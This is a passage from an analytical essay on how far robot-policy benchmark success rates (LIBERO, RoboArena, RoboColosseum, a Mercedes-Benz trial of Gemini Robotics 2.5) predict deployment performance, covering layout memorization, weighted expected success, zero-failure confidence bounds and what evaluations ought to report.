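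As on LIBERO, moving the objects farther and recording where the gripper goes would directly test for memorization. Testing the fine-tuned π0.5 in a second room would show whether its skill depends on the first, though the lighting, furniture and camera view would change along with the layout. RoboColosseum has the sites for a second-room test, but the study did not include one.

### What the sites have in common

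When policies are tested at many sites, both policies in a comparison face the same conditions, but the room, objects, lighting and instruction may all change from one comparison to the next. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to change only the camera angle or only an object's position. According to their automated report, for example, π0-FAST did worse in dim scenes, but those scenes may also have had harder tasks.

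Evaluators' choice of tasks also affects the results. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that evaluators choose tasks that seem feasible with the objects they have, and that RoboArena's tasks are still largely pick-and-place. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can choose harder tasks as policies improve. Harder tasks keep the comparisons informative, but average success could then stay the same while the policies get better.

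The hardware varies much less than the rooms. Every RoboArena site uses the DROID arm and its wrist camera, and RoboColosseum gives each type of robot a fixed set of cameras. RoboLab's simulated tests suggested that DROID-trained policies are sensitive to the wrist camera's position, and testing in hundreds of rooms with the same camera mount would not reveal this weakness. The DROID training data might also include scenes from some of the laboratories used in RoboArena, because several people, including Pertsch, Finn and Levine, worked on both projects.

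RoboColosseum is similarly linked to one of its entrants, MolmoAct2. Its two-armed robot follows the design used for MolmoAct2. The Open Track policies for that robot and for the SO-101 were trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. Some of MolmoAct2's developers also worked on RoboColosseum. Blind testing prevents operators from favoring MolmoAct2 in their scores, but it cannot remove any advantage that comes from the choice of hardware.

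RoboArena's rankings don't show whether a policy has memorized layouts, but its records could help researchers find out. Evaluators upload the camera images and robot motions from every episode. Researchers could take the episodes in which the requested object is away from the positions common in DROID's demonstrations and check whether failed grasps cluster at those positions anyway.

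## What a success rate supports about deployment

After training on local demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of attempts at RoboColosseum's two-armed tasks. Without such training, no system exceeded 13% in any task category. A company that wants to install a robot needs to know the success rate at its own site, and neither result is a good estimate of that unless the site resembles the test.

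The expected success rate at a site is a weighted average over the conditions that occur there:

expected success = Σ_c w_c · s_c

Here w_c is the share of attempts made under condition c, and s_c is the policy's success rate under that condition. One condition might be a soup can standing 14 centimeters from its usual place. Researchers can measure the success rates in advance, but the shares depend on the site, so somebody has to observe or estimate them there.

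### What a perfect score becomes

Singh and Kanjilal measured six of these success rates for π0.5 with LIBERO-PRO's shift test, which moves the target by up to 35 centimeters. If all six distances along the x axis are equally common at a site, the expected success rate is

(1.00 + 0.91 + 0.595 + 0.395 + 0.105 + 0.00) / 6 = 0.50

A policy with a perfect score on the usual layout would fail about half the time. The scores along the y axis give 46%.

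The shares would differ at other sites. The table applies the x-axis scores to four hypothetical sites and also includes RageVLA, which scored 0.965, 0.98, 0.88, 0.905, 0.865 and 0.445 at the same distances.

| Site | Where the target stands | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Always in its usual place | 100% | 96.5% |
| Small slips | Usual place 90% of the time, 7 cm away 10% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
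| Loose placement | Usual place 50%, 7 cm 30%, 14 cm 15%, 21 cm 5% | 88.2% | 95.4% |
| Even spread | Each of the six distances equally often | 50.1% | 84.0% |

π0.5 is the better choice for the first two sites and RageVLA for the other two. If the five shifted positions are equally common, π0.5 stays ahead only when the target is in its usual place in more than 92% of attempts.

Even the last row may overstate performance on an untidy table. If the target can be anywhere within a circle, long distances are more common than short ones, because rings of equal width cover more area farther from the center. Weighting π0.5's x-axis scores by ring area gives an average of about 25%, assuming the model performs equally well in every direction.

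Leaving out the episodes that no policy could solve raises RageVLA's score at 35 centimeters from 0.445 to 0.83. The higher figure is fairer for comparing policies, but if objects at a real site sometimes land out of reach, the estimate for that site should include those attempts because they still fail.

Object position is only one of many conditions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released policies on LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, completing each test three times. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for the three policies whose runs followed the official protocol.

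| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | Camera moved | Robot start changed | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 38.4 | 83.9 | 94.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 96.6 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 94.2 |

The ordinary scores of GR00T-N1.7 and Fast-WAM differ by less than 1.5 points, so they give a buyer little help in choosing between the two. GR00T-N1.7 would probably do better at a site where people often knock the camera, and Fast-WAM would probably do much better where the arm often starts in a new pose. The scores behind these predictions average over changes of many sizes, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for predicting a site's success rate.

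Conditions also occur together, and Fei and colleagues found that multiplying separate scores overestimates success when two things change at once. A common combination, such as a moved camera in dim light, therefore needs its own success rate in the sum. Jiang and colleagues raised the question of whether a drop in a perturbation test comes from memorization or weak generalization. The answer does not change the sum, but it matters for deciding how to repair the policy.

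### No failures in 200 attempts

π0.5 solved all 200 episodes with the target in its usual place, but its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 200 test attempts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, and lowering it takes far more testing. At that rate, a robot that makes one attempt a minute could still fail about seven times in an eight-hour shift.

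| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts without a failure | Time at one attempt per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 500 hours |

A single failure raises the requirement. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 attempts.

The bound also covers only the conditions of the test, in this case ten tasks whose targets hardly moved between starting states.

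Running more trials under the same conditions does not reduce uncertainty about untested ones. Suppose that 10% of the attempts at a site fall under untested conditions. After 200 successes in 200 trials under the tested conditions, the expected success rate at the site could be anywhere from about 89% to 100%. Another ten thousand successes under the tested conditions would raise the lower end only to 90%. A few dozen trials under the untested conditions would be much more useful.

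### When a fixed layout is acceptable

Layout memorization does no harm while the layout stays the same. A factory can bolt down the robot and the cameras, hold each part in a fixture, use an enclosure to keep the lighting constant, and return the arm to the same pose before every cycle. Nearly all the weight in the sum then falls on one tested condition, so the score from that condition is the right one to use. Conventional industrial robots have worked this way for decades, repeating positions that a technician taught them, often without a camera.

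This argument supports narrow tests as well as narrow policies. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the Fine-tune Track's demonstrations on site "to match deployment conditions". A developer who plans to collect demonstrations in the customer's own cell should also test there, because scores from 124 unfamiliar sites would underestimate how well the robot will do in that cell.

The argument holds only if the cell really stays within the tested range. For a cell, the sum has two terms:

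expected success = w · s_in + (1 − w) · s_out

where w is the share of attempts within the range. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time inside the range and 10% outside it, and the cell stays inside for 98% of attempts, the result is 97.2%. Two thirds of the failures come from the 2% of attempts outside the range, so improving the policy's ordinary score further would achieve less than keeping the fixtures in place.

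How tight the fixtures must be depends on the policy. In simulation, π0.5's success rate fell nine points when the target moved seven centimeters. On Zhang and colleagues' real robots, it lost about half of its successes when an object moved ten centimeters. A fixture that holds parts to within a few millimeters would keep them well inside both distances, but it would not help if someone remounted the camera or changed the arm's starting pose.

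Failures outside the range also tend to come in runs. A knocked camera affects every attempt until somebody notices. Two cells could each fail in 2% of attempts over a year, one through scattered missed grasps and the other through a full week in which nothing worked. The week-long failure is much worse for a production line, but it is also easier to prevent, because software can compare the camera image with a stored reference before each cycle and stop the robot when they differ. RoboChallenge's testers make this comparison by hand when they match a scene to a photograph.

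A stricter objection is that a perfectly fixed cell hardly needs a learned policy, since a programmed robot could repeat the same motion more cheaply and predictably. A learned policy is worth buying when something still varies, such as how parts lie in a bin or how soft a cloth is. The test then has to vary the same thing over the range that occurs in the factory, because a score from a fixed layout would not measure the policy's ability to handle that variation.

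### The 96% result at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on November 10. The company had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in designated containers with a 96% success rate. The project is still a proof of concept.

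The Slovenian magazine Monitor's report *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* describes a robot moving brackets from bulk bins into trays in the order the line required. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow.

This is better evidence for deployment than a LIBERO score because the robot did a real job on working lines at two plants. The loose brackets also lie at different angles and in different places, so replaying one stored grasp would not work.

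Much of the rest of the setup may have been fixed. The robot handled one kind of part, and a production line normally keeps its bins and trays in assigned places. Gasgoo does not report how far the bins, trays or robot moved between attempts. If they stayed in place, the result supports using the robot at those two stations with those brackets, and a third plant would need its own test. The result would support much broader use if people moved them around during the trial.

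Google also did not publish the figures needed to interpret the percentage. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. Monitor adds that Google did not say how many parts the robots sorted or how often people had to help them, and that it published no comparison with human workers.

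The precision of a 96% success rate depends on the number of trials. The 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99.9% for 24 successes in 25 attempts, and from 94.6% to 97.1% for 960 in 1,000.

The meaning of a success rate also depends on what counted as one attempt. If the robot placed each bracket correctly 96% of the time and a tray needs 20 brackets, it would fill only 44% of trays without an error. If the 96% referred to whole trays, the robot would place about 99.8% of brackets correctly. The rate could also mean something different if brackets that a worker straightened counted as successes.

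The 96% success rate is a poor guide to how the model performs on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in laboratory tests Gemini Robotics 2.5 closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous models managed 0%, 29% and 0% respectively. The progress is large, but a buyer who expected 96% on a new task could be badly disappointed.

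The starting points in that comparison also depend on the set-up. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports a 32% success rate for the earlier model on a dustpan task with Apollo and the same kind of five-fingered hand, while the later comparison starts from 0%. The two tests presumably used different robots, tools or layouts, which the word "dustpan" doesn't distinguish. On the same hardware, the earlier model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, so even two halves of one job can need separate success rates.

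### Homes that were not in the training data

Unlike a factory cell, a home cannot be kept as it was during a policy's training. The strongest evidence that a policy can work in new homes comes from Black and colleagues (2025), who introduced π0.5. Their training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. They tested the policy in three homes outside the training data, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and tidying a bedroom. Memorized positions from the training homes would have helped little, because the rooms, furniture and objects were all new.

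Black and colleagues also trained versions of the policy on different numbers of homes, up to 104, and tested each in mock-up homes absent from its training data. Performance rose with the number of training homes. At 104, the policy did about as well as a version also trained on data from the test homes.

That comparison is more informative than the scores themselves. A low score in a new home might mean that the home is unfamiliar or that the chore is hard. The version trained in the test homes did the same chores in familiar rooms, which it could have memorized. It gained little from this, so unfamiliar rooms were no longer the main obstacle for these tasks. Few of the benchmarks discussed earlier include such a control, though RoboCasa365 showed a similar rise with the number of kitchens in simulation.

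The experiment does not show that the policy is ready for any home. The scores measure progress through a task, so a robot that puts away most of the dishes gets most of the credit even though the job is unfinished. Three real homes are also a small sample, however many attempts the robot makes in each. If the homes were a random selection and the policy worked well in all three, the 95% upper bound on the share of homes where it would not work is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. Bringing that bound below 5% would require the policy to work well in all of 59 randomly selected homes.

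Newer results from RoboColosseum cover many more places and are less encouraging, with π0.5 among the systems that rarely completed a task. The two findings are compatible because the home tests used familiar kinds of chores in unfamiliar rooms, while RoboColosseum's Open Track changed both the task and the room in every comparison and used a different version of π0.5. The home tests are more relevant to a company that offers a fixed list of chores, and the Open Track is more relevant to one that lets customers ask for anything.

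### Failures and interventions per hour

A site pays for failures by the hour or the shift, so a success rate per attempt also needs a speed:

failures per hour = attempts per hour × failure rate

At 60 attempts an hour, a 96% success rate means 2.4 failures an hour. Gasgoo reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 works 20% to 30% faster than earlier models. At the same success rate, a robot working 25% faster would complete more work, but it would also fail three times an hour and need more attention.

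First-hand field figures of this kind are hard to find, and the Mercedes-Benz trial did not provide any. The developers of π*0.6, the successor model, published running times in 2025. Their robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. They also report that reinforcement learning more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

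A long run shows that the robot did not break down or get permanently stuck. It does not give a failure rate, because individual drinks or folds can go wrong while the robot keeps working. If interventions occur at random times, T hours without one give a 95% upper bound of about 3/T interventions per hour. Two hours of folding without an intervention are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per hour, or 12 per eight-hour shift. Showing that a robot needs less than one per shift takes about 24 hours without any, preferably spread over several days and homes.

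### What to report

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* is a useful example of how to report some of the information that a success rate leaves out. For each policy, it reports the number of trials, the variation between three runs, separate scores for each changed factor, the computing time per decision and the peak memory use. It also records the model weights and commands used and any departures from the official protocol. Each result is labeled protocol-faithful, near-reproduction or pending verification, and only protocol-faithful results count in strict comparisons. The two highest LIBERO averages among the six policies, 98.1% and 97.9%, don't have that label, so a conventional leaderboard would have ranked less certain results first.

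All the benchmark's tests use simulated LIBERO scenes, so a claim about a particular factory or home needs further information. The word "industrial" in the benchmark's name refers to the companies that released the policies, and none of the tasks are industrial.

| Item | What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | Where objects, cameras and the arm started, and whether any data came from the test site | To tell familiar conditions from new ones |
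| Test conditions | The same details for the test, with photographs or coordinates | To compare the test with the intended site |
| Size of changes | Centimeters, degrees and light levels | To decide how tightly to control the site |
| Trials | Attempts, distinct layouts, sites and training runs | To calculate the uncertainty |
| Failures by condition | Successes and attempts for each condition, including combinations | To apply the site's own shares |
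| Human help and speed | Interventions, retries and attempts per hour | To estimate staffing and output |
| Cost of a failure | What went wrong and what it took to recover | To compare different kinds of failure |

Counts are better than percentages because a reader can turn "17 of 20 with the bin 10 centimeters to the left" into a percentage and an error margin, but cannot recover the counts from a percentage alone.

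The last row can reverse a choice between two policies. Suppose that policy A drops a part in 4% of attempts and picks it up again in 10 seconds, while policy B puts the wrong part in a tray in 1% of attempts and stops the line for five minutes. Over 1,000 attempts, A loses about 7 minutes and B loses 50, although B has the higher success rate. Safety can matter more than success rate or lost time. A success check like LIBERO's, which ignores what the arm bumps into, would be unsuitable where the arm could hit a glass of hot coffee or a person's hand.
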